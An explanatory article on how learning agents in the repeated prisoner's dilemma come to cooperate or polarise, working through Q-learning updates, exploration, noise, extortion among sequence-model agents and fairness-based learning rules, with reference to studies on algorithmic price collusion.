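# Cooperation and polarisation among interacting learning AI agents

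## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the agents that learn to play it

Software agents that learn from experience increasingly interact with other learning agents, often the same ones repeatedly. Many of these interactions are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Price setting is a well-studied case. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite a 2015 count in which a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers used pricing algorithms. They also cite a study of German petrol stations, where such tools raised margins only if several competitors had adopted them. Cooperation between sellers means high prices, so "cooperation" is not a term of praise here.

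Researchers want to know whether agents that track their partners' behaviour settle into stable cooperation or polarise, ending near full cooperation or near full defection. Much of the work uses one game, the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), its discovery is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners to make the idea accessible to psychologists.

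### One round and many

Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. The table gives a player's own payoff, with the numbers used for the agents in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019).

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
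| **Defect** | T = 4 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 4 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is one point better either way, so a player who cares only about this round defects whatever they expect the other to do. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only outcome from which neither player gains by changing course alone. Equivalently, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. The payoffs also satisfy 2R > T + S, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2 a round, less than the 3 they would each get from steady cooperation.

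Repetition changes the incentives because a partner can respond later to what a player does now. Here, an encounter is one whole repeated game between the same two agents. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. We can also interpret δ as the chance that another round follows, an equivalence John Nash pointed out in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Under that interpretation, an encounter lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten when δ = 0.9.

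A partner playing grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round. The other player can cooperate throughout, or defect now and face mutual defection afterwards.

Cooperate throughout: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ) = 3/(1 − δ)

Defect now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ) = 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging, cooperation is at least as good when

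δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

The defector gains one point now and loses two in every later round, and above a discount factor of 1/3 the later losses outweigh the gain. This threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) has its algorithms play a game in which T is 50, P is 25 and R is 32, 40 or 48, and the same formula gives thresholds of 0.72, 0.4 and 0.08. The argument also requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they both know, neither can be punished for defecting in that round, so both defect. Defecting in the round before then has no effect on what follows, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

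Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not inevitable. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 and does not change the partner's later play, so permanent defection by both players remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. Whether a player should cooperate depends on what it expects the other to do. Kasberger and colleagues describe a simple way to measure this, in which a player chooses between grim trigger and always defecting and believes that its partner has chosen one of the same two strategies. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.5, grim trigger is the better choice only if the player assigns a probability above 1 in 2 to its partner having chosen it too. At δ = 0.9, any probability above 1 in 18 is enough.

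### Four strategies and one mistake

Strategies that all cooperate with each other can look identical until a player makes a mistake. Three of the most common strategies, tit-for-tat, grim trigger (described above) and win-stay-lose-shift, start by cooperating. After that, tit-for-tat copies the partner's last action, while win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players chose the same action in the last round and otherwise defects. A fourth common strategy, always defect, defects in every round. In the table, two copies of each strategy play each other, and the first player defects in round 2, which is a mistake for every strategy except always defect. The first letter is that player's action.

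| Strategy of both | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average payoff each from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | 2 |
| Grim trigger | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD | 1 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | 3 |
| Always defect | DD | DD | DD | DD | DD | 1 |

Tit-for-tat players keep punishing each other's last punishment, and grim trigger players never return to cooperation. Under win-stay-lose-shift, one round of mutual defection follows, and because both players have then done the same thing, both return to cooperation. This forgiveness also weakens the deterrent against deliberate defection. A player who defects on purpose against win-stay-lose-shift gains one point now and loses only two points in the single round that follows, so the threat works only if δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), here 1/2. In Kasberger and colleagues'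 game with R = 32, the formula gives a value above 1, so win-stay-lose-shift is not an equilibrium there, however patient the players are.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all sixteen deterministic rules that an agent can build from the last round's two actions (four possible outcomes, two possible responses to each). They tested whether each rule is a best reply to itself after every outcome, including outcomes that only a mistake produces. Three rules pass over a range of discount factors: always defect at any value, grim trigger above 1/3 and win-stay-lose-shift above 1/2. Tit-for-tat fails above 1/3 because, as the table shows, a player caught in the feud would earn more by cooperating when its turn to retaliate comes than by carrying on. It passes at exactly δ = 1/3, where the alternatives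 tie, but only because of the particular payoffs used here.

What an agent can observe limits which of these strategies it can learn. Anastassacos and colleagues let each agent see only its partner's most recent action. That leaves four deterministic rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and the reverse of tit-for-tat. The agents cannot learn grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift, since both also depend on the agent's own last action. Longer memory allows more rules but gives the agent many more situations to learn about. One round of memory gives 4 possible histories, two rounds give 16 and three give 64.

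### How an agent learns to play

A reinforcement learner acts, receives payoffs and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action from what it has observed. It is not told about grim trigger or discounting sums. Most of the two-player studies use Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with a row for each observed state and a column for each action. With one round of memory there are four states (CC, CD, DC and DD, own action first) and two actions, so the table has eight entries. The entry Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the total discounted payoff from taking action a in state s and playing as well as it can afterwards.

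In each round the agent looks up the row for the current state and usually takes the action with the higher entry. Now and then it picks at random instead, because an action it never tries is one whose value it never corrects. How often it does so is its exploration rate. Anastassacos and colleagues held the rate at 5% for play in the dilemma, while Kasberger and colleagues started with frequent random moves and let the rate decay towards zero. After both players have moved, the agent receives its payoff r, observes the new state s′ and corrects the one entry it has just used:

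Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The term in brackets is a new estimate, equal to the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. The smaller α is, the longer past payoffs influence the agent's estimates.

Take an agent with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 whose partner plays grim trigger. Both have been cooperating, so the state is CC, and the agent tries defecting at random. It receives 4, and the new state is DC. From here the partner will defect for good, and the best the agent can do is to take 1 a round, worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose the table already holds that value for DC, while the entry for defecting in CC stands at 25. The update gives

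0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 10) = 22.5 + 1.3 = 23.8.

The entry has fallen even though the agent has just collected the highest payoff in the game. If this happens in enough encounters, the entry sinks towards 13, well below the 30 that steady cooperation is worth, and the agent has in effect learned that the partner retaliates. This takes many rounds because each round corrects only one entry. Kasberger and colleagues stopped training only when neither of two paired learners had changed its preferred action in any state for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in all, whereas people need only a few encounters. The designer also chooses the starting values. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) began with every entry near zero, while Kasberger and colleagues began with positive values lower than any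 the game could yield.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of keeping a table of values. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) calls these two approaches policy-based and value-based learning. A policy-gradient agent samples its actions from a policy with adjustable parameters. When an action turns out better than expected, the parameters shift to make it more likely, and when it turns out worse, they shift to make it less likely. In the simplest case, a single number θ sets the probability of cooperating, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After a cooperative move that does better than expected, θ grows by the step size times the surplus over the expected payoff times (1 − p). Starting from θ = 0, where p is 0.5, a surplus of 2 and a step size of 0.1 take θ to 0.1 and p to about 0.525.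 Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches, with one part of the agent learning what payoff to expect and the other using that estimate to judge whether an action did better or worse. Policy-gradient learners can settle into cooperating six times in ten, whereas a Q-learner of the kind described above has one preferred action in each state and departs from it only when exploring.

### When the partner learns too

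A single Q-learning agent in a fixed environment is guaranteed to converge to the true values of its Q-table entries if it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. An environment is fixed if the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of payoffs and next states. An opponent that plays tit-for-tat, or any other unchanging rule based on the last round, meets that condition.

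Usui and Ueda conclude that the standard application of reinforcement learning to games breaks down when the partner is also learning. The true value of defecting in state CC is 13 against grim trigger, but 40 against a partner who always cooperates, because the agent can take 4 in every round. Cooperating in CC with that second partner is worth slightly less, at 39. A learning partner may drift from one of these policies towards the other while the agent is still averaging its payoffs, so its estimate of an action's value mixes the results of policies the partner no longer follows. The agent can't detect the drift from its state, because CC looks the same before and after, and its own actions help cause the partner to change.

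Researchers handle the difficulty in different ways, and results from one approach do not automatically hold for another. Usui and Ueda have the players take turns learning a best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed, so each learner faces a fixed environment during its turn. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) covers the case in which both players learn simultaneously. Anastassacos and colleagues also let all agents learn at once, but clear each agent's stored experience after every training episode so that it learns only from recent behaviour. None of these approaches restores the single-agent guarantee for two agents learning at the same time. Since the game has several equilibria, even a proof that learning converges would leave the question, raised by Bertrand and colleagues, of which type of equilibrium the agents reach. That depends on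 the learning dynamics.

### Three kinds of learning agent

Learning agents differ in what changes as they learn and when it changes. In the first kind, playing the game changes the stored numbers that determine the agent's behaviour, such as the entries in a Q-table or the weights of a neural network. Q-learners and policy-gradient learners are of this kind while they train. The numbers change slowly, and the changes carry over from one encounter to the next.

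Agents of the second kind adapt within an encounter without changing their weights. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) use sequence models, which are networks that read the whole history of the encounter so far and produce the next action. They trained one such agent against a wide range of fixed opponents in 100-round encounters, without telling it which opponent it faced. In tests, the agent identified its opponent from the opponent's moves and switched to the best reply before the encounter ended. Language models that play with a transcript of earlier rounds usually adapt in this way too.

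The third kind has a policy fixed before play begins. For example, each opponent in Weis and colleagues' experiment is defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Such an agent can respond to its partner in every round, as tit-for-tat does, without learning. A policy can also become fixed after a period of learning. Kasberger and colleagues freeze their Q-learners once training ends and then measure cooperation over 1,000 further rounds, so they report the behaviour of learned policies that no longer change.

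One agent can combine these. In the main experiment by Weis and colleagues, agents adapt during an encounter, and the training algorithm also updates their weights between encounters. The difference between the second kind and the third is also a matter of degree, because a sequence model with frozen weights is, strictly speaking, a fixed rule that turns histories into actions. It differs from tit-for-tat in how much of the history it uses. Tit-for-tat responds to a defection in round 90 exactly as it would in round 2, while the sequence model can use the 89 earlier rounds as evidence about its opponent.

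## Whether two agents that remember each other learn to cooperate

In the simplest case, the same two agents interact in every round, and each sees what both did in earlier rounds. Even then, the claim that agents learn stable cooperation can mean several things, and some results that seem to conflict concern different versions of the claim.

### What "stable" can mean

Cooperation can be stable in the sense that it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent would gain by changing its strategy alone. This depends on the agents' incentives, not on whether they learn. Cooperation can also be stable in the sense that the agents learn to cooperate again after a disturbance, such as a few random moves or a run of unusual payoffs that distorts their estimates. Finally, agents can learn to cooperate from a random start, but very few pairs may do so even when cooperation is an equilibrium.

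Always defect and win-stay-lose-shift show how these meanings differ. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, both are equilibria and both recover from small disturbances. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that a strategy recovers whenever the action it prescribes is strictly better than the alternative in every state, for both Q-learning and actor-critic learning. In Q-learning, a small error in an agent's table does not change which action it ranks higher, so neither agent changes its behaviour. Each agent therefore faces a fixed environment, and its estimates gradually return to the true values.

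Whether an error counts as small depends on the gap in value between the two actions. If both agents play win-stay-lose-shift and never explore, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting instead earns 4 now and 1 in the next round, when both defect, before cooperation resumes, for a total of 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2. Errors that add up to more than 0.8 therefore reverse the ranking. If both agents always defect, defecting is worth 10 and cooperating 9, so the errors must add up to more than 1. By this measure, mutual defection is slightly more robust to errors than mutual cooperation.

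The proof describes the average course of learning when the learning rate is small, but actual learners fluctuate around that average. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) simulated 1,000 pairs from random starting tables. The share of pairs playing always defect rose at first and then fell, while the share playing win-stay-lose-shift kept rising until it passed 80%. Without the fluctuations, at most 40 to 50% of starts led to win-stay-lose-shift. So learners can easily miss the win-stay-lose-shift equilibrium and end up at always defect, but given enough noise and time they tend to leave always defect, and they seldom leave win-stay-lose-shift once they reach it.

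Cooperation can persist even when agents keep changing policies. In another simulation, Geng and colleagues let agents in a population choose among 100 ready-made rules for responding to a partner's last action. The agents went from always defecting to tit-for-tat, and then to a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgives about a quarter of defections. After that they cycled between the generous rule, always cooperating, and doing the opposite of what the partner had just done. The cooperation rate stayed close to one throughout the cycle.

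### Why memory alone does not bring cooperation

An agent's memory gives its partner a reason to cooperate only once the agent's policy responds to what the partner does. Two untrained agents act roughly at random. Against a partner that cooperates half the time whatever happens, defecting earns 2.5 a round on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so each agent first learns to defect. The pair can reach mutual defection before either agent learns to reward cooperation.

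In an early experiment, Sandholm and Crites (1996) paired two Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and did not see a high rate of cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect the trials were too short and had too little exploration. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) found that always-defect equilibria could attract learners more strongly than cooperative ones.

Memory and accurate information do not guarantee that two agents will learn to cooperate. Suppose that both agents know each other's current policy exactly, so they make no estimation errors, and that each switches immediately to the best reply. The 16 deterministic policies with one round of memory give 256 possible starting pairs. Barfuss and Meylahn calculated that, whatever the payoffs, discount factor and exploration rate, at most 4 of these pairs lead to win-stay-lose-shift, the one equilibrium that supports cooperation robustly.

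### Learning rate, discount factor and exploration

Agents do much better when they move only part of the way towards the best reply. The figure of 40 to 50% comes from agents that adjust this way but still have perfect information, with a discount factor of 0.99 and learning and exploration rates below about 0.1. When either rate is higher, more than half of the starts end in always defect.

Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern with standard Q-learning. With a low learning rate, which they describe as strong memory, and a high discount factor, both agents came to act much like win-stay-lose-shift players. With weaker memory or a lower discount factor, the agents came to tolerate each other's defections. Since an agent that is never punished for defecting does best by defecting, cooperation became unstable and the always-defect strategy took over.

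Geng and colleagues express the discount-factor thresholds in terms of the cost c to a cooperator and the benefit b to its partner. The threshold is c/b for grim trigger and c/(b − c) for win-stay-lose-shift. Both rise as the benefit shrinks relative to the cost. For win-stay-lose-shift, the threshold is only 1/4 when the benefit is five times the cost, but it reaches 1 when the benefit is twice the cost, and no discount factor is high enough.

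In a simulation of the repeated game, averaged over 100 runs, agents that began with always defect moved to win-stay-lose-shift. The benefit of cooperating was five times the cost. The discount factor was 0.999, far above the threshold of 1/4, so the simulation provides little evidence about what happens near that threshold.

An agent has to explore to discover the benefits of cooperation, but each random defection interrupts cooperation. These interruptions make continued cooperation less valuable, so agents have to be more patient for win-stay-lose-shift to remain an equilibrium. For the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the condition that Barfuss and Meylahn derive simplifies to δ > 0.5/(1 − ε)², where δ is the discount factor and ε is the exploration rate.

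| Exploration rate | Lowest discount factor at which win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | none |

Exploration can stop grim trigger from being an equilibrium when agents are very patient. In one of the games that Barfuss and Meylahn study, each agent gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 1.5 and the exploited agent loses 0.2. By their condition, grim trigger is an equilibrium at an exploration rate of 1% only if the discount factor is below about 0.986. A more patient agent does better by cooperating after mutual defection. It loses 0.2 in most rounds, but eventually its partner cooperates at random, and the pair begins another long spell of cooperation. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the loss from being exploited is too large for this to be worthwhile,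 so there is no upper limit on the discount factor.

Too little exploration can produce cooperation that is not an equilibrium. Geng and colleagues analyse two identical Q-learners that have no memory of earlier rounds, so neither can punish the other and defecting is always the better action. Yet agents with optimistic starting values settle into cooperating most of the time if the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), where b is the benefit of cooperation and c is its cost. This threshold is 0.29 when the benefit is twice the cost.

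This happens because the agents update only the entries they use. While both prefer to cooperate, they rarely defect, so the value of defecting rises slowly. Once it exceeds the value of cooperating, both agents start to defect, and the value of defecting drops quickly because they now update that entry in nearly every round. The value of cooperating is still high, so they go back to cooperating. According to the formula for this case, agents with an exploration rate of 1% prefer cooperation more than 99% of the time. Agents that start with optimistic values reach this state and return to it, although either would gain by leaving it. A high cooperation rate in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the agents have learned to reciprocate.

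Ding and colleagues found that more exploration could help or hurt cooperation, depending on which joint patterns of play the two agents had fallen into, so no single exploration rate is best in all cases.

### How noise helps pairs escape from defection

To isolate the effect of noise, Barfuss and Meylahn had each agent keep its policy fixed for a batch of rounds, then update its table using averages over the batch. A batch of one round is ordinary learning after every move, while an infinitely large batch gives exact averages and so removes the noise. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, an exploration rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.3, over 80% of pairs ended up playing win-stay-lose-shift. This is about twice the best result without noise, and noise-free pairs mostly end in defection at that learning rate. The result held for many other settings, but cooperation stayed low at an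 exploration rate of 0.3.

A small calculation with the Q-learning update shows how chance can move a pair out of mutual defection. Take the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.3. Both agents always defect, and after mutual defection each values defecting at 10 and cooperating at 9. An agent that tries cooperating alone gets 0, and its estimate stays at 9. If both happen to try it in the same round, each gets 3, and both estimates rise to

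0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (3 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.9.

If their next attempts also coincide, the estimates reach about 10.5. Both agents now prefer to cooperate after mutual defection, the move that distinguishes win-stay-lose-shift from grim trigger. Because both agents receive the lucky payoffs at the same time, they change together, and neither has to cooperate alone for long.

Cooperation takes a long time to emerge when it depends on luck. Agents that updated after every round needed on the order of a million rounds to reach high cooperation, and agents that learned in batches needed on the order of 100,000. Barfuss and Meylahn argue that designers and competition regulators should consider how long agents take to cooperate as well as what behaviour they eventually learn. That seems right because, for example, few pairs of sellers will set prices against each other a million times under unchanged conditions.

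Noise can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the game's payoffs. Barfuss and Meylahn only hypothesise that their result arises because win-stay-lose-shift withstands noise better than the other equilibria. Geng and colleagues work out a simpler case, the one-round stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. Fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size, and the rate at which pairs switch between equilibria falls exponentially as batches grow. In their example, the payoffs are 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Pairs leave mutual defection far more often than mutual cooperation, so noise helps cooperation. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 2.2 instead of 4, the same formulas imply that pairs would leave cooperation more easily than defection, and noise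 would hinder cooperation.

### Training against a mixed pool of partners

Unlike the Q-learners above, the sequence models that Weis and colleagues trained also adapt within an encounter. In their game, each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the cooperator scores −1. Cooperating therefore gives the other player only twice what the cooperator loses, so win-stay-lose-shift is not an equilibrium. However, these agents can base their choices on more than the last round.

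Each learning agent spent half of its training encounters with another learning agent and half with a randomly drawn fixed opponent, and it was not told which kind of partner it had. The team tested two training algorithms, a standard actor-critic method and predictive policy improvement, which trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead for each possible action, and becomes more likely to choose the action with the better simulated payoff. The network then trains again on the resulting encounters. Averaged over ten random seeds, the learning agents converged to cooperating with each other under both algorithms.

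Mutual defection replaced this cooperation when the team made either of two changes to the set-up. In one version, they removed the fixed opponents, so that learning agents met only each other. In the other, they kept the mixed pool but told each agent at the start whom it faced, giving it either a fixed opponent's exact action probabilities or a marker for a fellow learner. The second version is the cleaner test because it changed only what the agents knew about their partners. In the first, the team also changed the predictive agents' pretraining data, replacing 200,000 encounters between random fixed players with random sequences of actions.

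The proposed explanation for why agents cooperate less when they know more is that an agent which has to work out its partner's policy during the encounter is open to extortion. Suppose a player cooperates in eight rounds out of ten as long as its partner always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. A partner that gives in earns 0.6 a round on average, half of the extortionist's 1.2, but refusing would earn it roughly nothing. An agent that adapts to maximise its own payoff will therefore give in.

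Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They froze the weights of the agent described earlier, which had trained only against fixed opponents, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, using its tendency to adapt to push it into cooperating on unequal terms. New agents earned an average of about 0.9 when trained with predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 when trained with the actor-critic method, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

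Next, they trained two extortionists against each other. Each still adapted during an encounter, so each responded to the other's extortion by cooperating more. Training reinforced this response, and both policies became more cooperative over many encounters. The mixed pool combines these stages. Fixed opponents keep rewarding agents for adapting, adapting exposes them to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion leads to cooperation. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort their partners early in an encounter. They went on to cooperate more with fellow learners and mostly defected against fixed opponents that did not reciprocate.

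The evidence for the last stage is weaker under the actor-critic method. Pairs of extortionists first moved towards cooperation, but with some random seeds they later fell back into mutual defection. The team attributes this to unstable training.

The result also rests on several assumptions:

- Half of all training encounters are with partners that do not learn and respond only to the last round, and these partners are spread evenly over all such policies. The experiment does not establish how many fixed opponents are enough, or how varied they must be.
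- Agents observe every action without error, and encounters are long enough both to identify a partner and to influence it.
- Agents do not exploit the known end of the encounter. An agent that reasoned backwards from round 100 would defect throughout, and the team relies on its small networks to behave as if the game had no end.
- For the actor-critic agents, the team searched over training settings in each experiment and reported the best.

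Weis and colleagues suggest that foundation models, which train on diverse data and adapt to what they read, could learn to cooperate in the same way. This is an extrapolation from their own network, a small recurrent model with 128 hidden units. They also prove that predictive policy improvement has resting points, at which no small change to an agent's model would make it predict the resulting play better. They do not prove that agents cooperate at these points.

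### When other learning rules displace selfish ones

All of these agents try to increase only their own payoff. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, asked whether such selfish learning would survive if learning rules competed. Their learners start with random policies based on the last round. Each learner repeatedly considers a slightly altered policy and adopts it only if it earns more against the partner's current policy. In the same game that Weis and colleagues later used, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of 100,000 runs, and most other runs ended near mutual defection. Pairs that started out always defecting continued to defect, however large the benefit of cooperation.

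This is far below the 80% that Barfuss and Meylahn report, probably for at least two reasons. First, the benefit of cooperating was only twice its cost, which rules out win-stay-lose-shift as an equilibrium, and McAvoy and colleagues found that selfish pairs did better as the benefit grew. Second, their learners evaluate each change exactly and never accept one that lowers their payoff, so they lack the errors that can move Q-learners out of mutual defection.

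Under the competing rule, fairness-mediated team learning, the learner mostly accepts changes that raise the two players' combined payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. One such learner is usually enough to get a selfish partner to cooperate. If both begin by defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the learner starts to cooperate occasionally to raise the total. It then earns less than its partner, and the changes it accepts to narrow the gap move it towards cooperating only when the partner does. Once its cooperation is conditional enough, the selfish partner does best by cooperating too.

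The learner needs to optimise both the combined payoff and fairness. When it optimised only the combined payoff, it tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it. When it optimised only fairness, the two agents received equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules spread through a population according to the payoffs they produced. The outcome depended on how long players learned before their payoffs were compared. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won, because fairness-mediated learning lowers payoffs at first and raises them later. Beyond about 60 steps, fairness-mediated learning took over, even from a starting share of one in a thousand. In between, whichever rule was already common enough could avoid being replaced by the other.

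Selfish learning survived in games where selfish pairs already achieve a high combined payoff, including some where the players do best by taking turns. Fairness-mediated learning, the competing rule, also requires knowing the partner's payoff, which a standard Q-learner does not observe. The simulations included only these two rules, so they do not show whether fairness-mediated learning would survive against others.

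## What polarisation means and how learning produces it

Pairs of learning agents often end up near full cooperation or full defection, as most pairs did in the simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn and by McAvoy and colleagues. The word "polarisation" fits this result, but it can refer to three different patterns, and a study designed to detect one can easily miss the others.

### Three patterns and how to measure them

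In policy saturation, one agent's probability of cooperating in a given situation moves close to 0 or 1. One way to measure it is to average |2p − 1| over the agent's choices, where p is its probability of cooperating in the situation it faces. The result is 0 if the agent always chooses between the two actions with equal probability, and 1 if it never randomises. This works for policy-gradient learners, whose probabilities can take any value. It is of little use for Q-learners, which prefer one action in every state from the start. An untrained Q-learner with an exploration rate of 5% already picks its preferred action 97.5% of the time. For Q-learners, the gap between the two actions' Q-values in each state is more informative, because it determines how much bad luck it would take to reverse the preference.

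Divergence between runs means that the same set-up ends near full cooperation in some runs or pairs and near full defection in others. Detecting it requires many runs that differ only in their random draws. If the runs' final cooperation rates have mean m and variance V, then V is at most m(1 − m). The ratio V/[m(1 − m)] is 0 when all runs end at the same intermediate rate and 1 when some runs end at exactly 0 and the rest at exactly 1.

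In a split within a population, some agents persistently cooperate while others persistently defect. The same ratio measures this split if V is the variance between agents within one run. Persistence needs a separate check, because agents that alternate between long periods of cooperating and defecting can look like a split at any one moment. Comparing each agent's cooperation rate in two widely separated periods shows whether the cooperators are still the same agents.

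Researchers who pool agents from many runs can't distinguish divergence between runs from a split within them. The variance across all the agents equals the variance between run averages plus the average variance within runs. A histogram with one peak at full defection and another at full cooperation could come from runs that each settle at one extreme, or from runs whose agents divide between the two.

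Polarisation of opinions usually means that people's views on an issue move apart into opposing camps. A split within a population of learning agents resembles this, but it concerns what the agents do. Policy saturation and divergence between runs do not require opposing camps within a population, since the first can occur in a single agent and the second can occur when all the agents in each population act alike. Some learning agents do hold beliefs, but these are forecasts of what their partners will do, and every encounter tests them. Two agents that each expect the other to defect hold the same belief about their partners.

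### Tit-for-tat and the 50% average

Tit-for-tat is a hard case because its policy is fully saturated, but its behaviour need not be extreme. The policy is saturated because it copies the partner's last action with certainty, so how often it cooperates depends on the partner. It cooperates in every round with another tit-for-tat player, half of the time with a partner that tosses a coin, and only in the first round with a partner that always defects. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally choose the wrong action, all four outcomes become equally common in the long run, however rare the mistakes are, and each player cooperates half of the time.

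An average cooperation rate of 50% can occur with any of the three patterns, or with none of them. Every row of the table has this average. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and agents in a large population pair up at random for each encounter.

| What the agents do | Policy saturation | Divergence between runs | Split within a population | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All toss a coin in every round | No | No | No | 2 for everyone |
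| All play tit-for-tat, and the two players in each pair retaliate in turn | Yes | No | No | 2 for everyone |
| All cooperate in half of the runs, and all defect in the other half | Yes | Yes | No | 3 in half of the runs, 1 in the rest |
| In every run, half always cooperate and half always defect | Yes | No | Yes | 1.5 for cooperators, 2.5 for defectors |

The coin-tossers in the first row could each earn more by defecting, but other unsaturated policies can form an equilibrium. McAvoy and colleagues list four types of symmetric equilibrium among strategies that remember one round: both players cooperate, both defect, they alternate, or they use equalisers, which make the partner's payoff independent of what the partner does.

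Suppose two very patient players each cooperate with probability 2/3 after the other cooperates and 1/3 after the other defects. A player loses 1 point by cooperating but gains 3 points whenever the other cooperates. Cooperating now raises the chance that the other cooperates in the next round from 1/3 to 2/3, for an average gain of 3 × 1/3 = 1 point. This gain offsets the loss, so neither player can do better by changing its policy. Both cooperate half of the time, without polarisation.

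### How a small difference in expectations grows

Learners can leave the middle because each agent's expectations affect what its partner experiences. To see how, suppose an agent chooses either tit-for-tat or always defect at the start of each encounter and keeps to it. With discount factor δ, the agent's total payoffs are as follows.

| Own strategy | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
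|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3/(1 − δ) | δ/(1 − δ) |
| **Always defect** | 4 + δ/(1 − δ) | 1/(1 − δ) |

Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat earns exactly 1 point less than always defect, because it cooperates once before it retaliates. Against another tit-for-tat player, it earns (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) points more. If a share x of potential partners are reciprocators, meaning that they play tit-for-tat, then tit-for-tat is the better choice when

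x · (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) > 1 − x, or x > (1 − δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 0.5, an agent gains 1 point by playing tit-for-tat with a reciprocator and loses 1 by playing it with a defector, so the threshold is 1/2. At δ = 0.9, the gain is 17 points and the loss is still 1, so the threshold is 1/18. These match the thresholds given earlier for grim trigger, which behaves exactly like tit-for-tat against these two partners.

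Now let two agents with δ = 0.5 learn what to expect from each other. Each keeps an estimate e of the probability that its partner will play tit-for-tat, and plays tit-for-tat itself if e is above 1/2. The partner's first move reveals which strategy it has chosen. After each encounter, the agent updates its estimate by exponential smoothing, a running average that here gives a weight of 0.1 to the latest observation:

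e ← 0.9 · e + 0.1 · (1 if the partner played tit-for-tat, 0 if it always defected)

If both agents start at 0.55, both play tit-for-tat, so each meets a reciprocator. Their estimates rise to 0.595 after one encounter and to 1 − 0.45 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.945 after 20. If both start at 0.45, both defect, and their estimates fall to 0.405 after one encounter and to 0.45 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.055 after 20. The two pairs play the same game and learn in the same way, but the gap between their estimates grows from 0.1 to about 0.89 because each pair's experience confirms what it expected.

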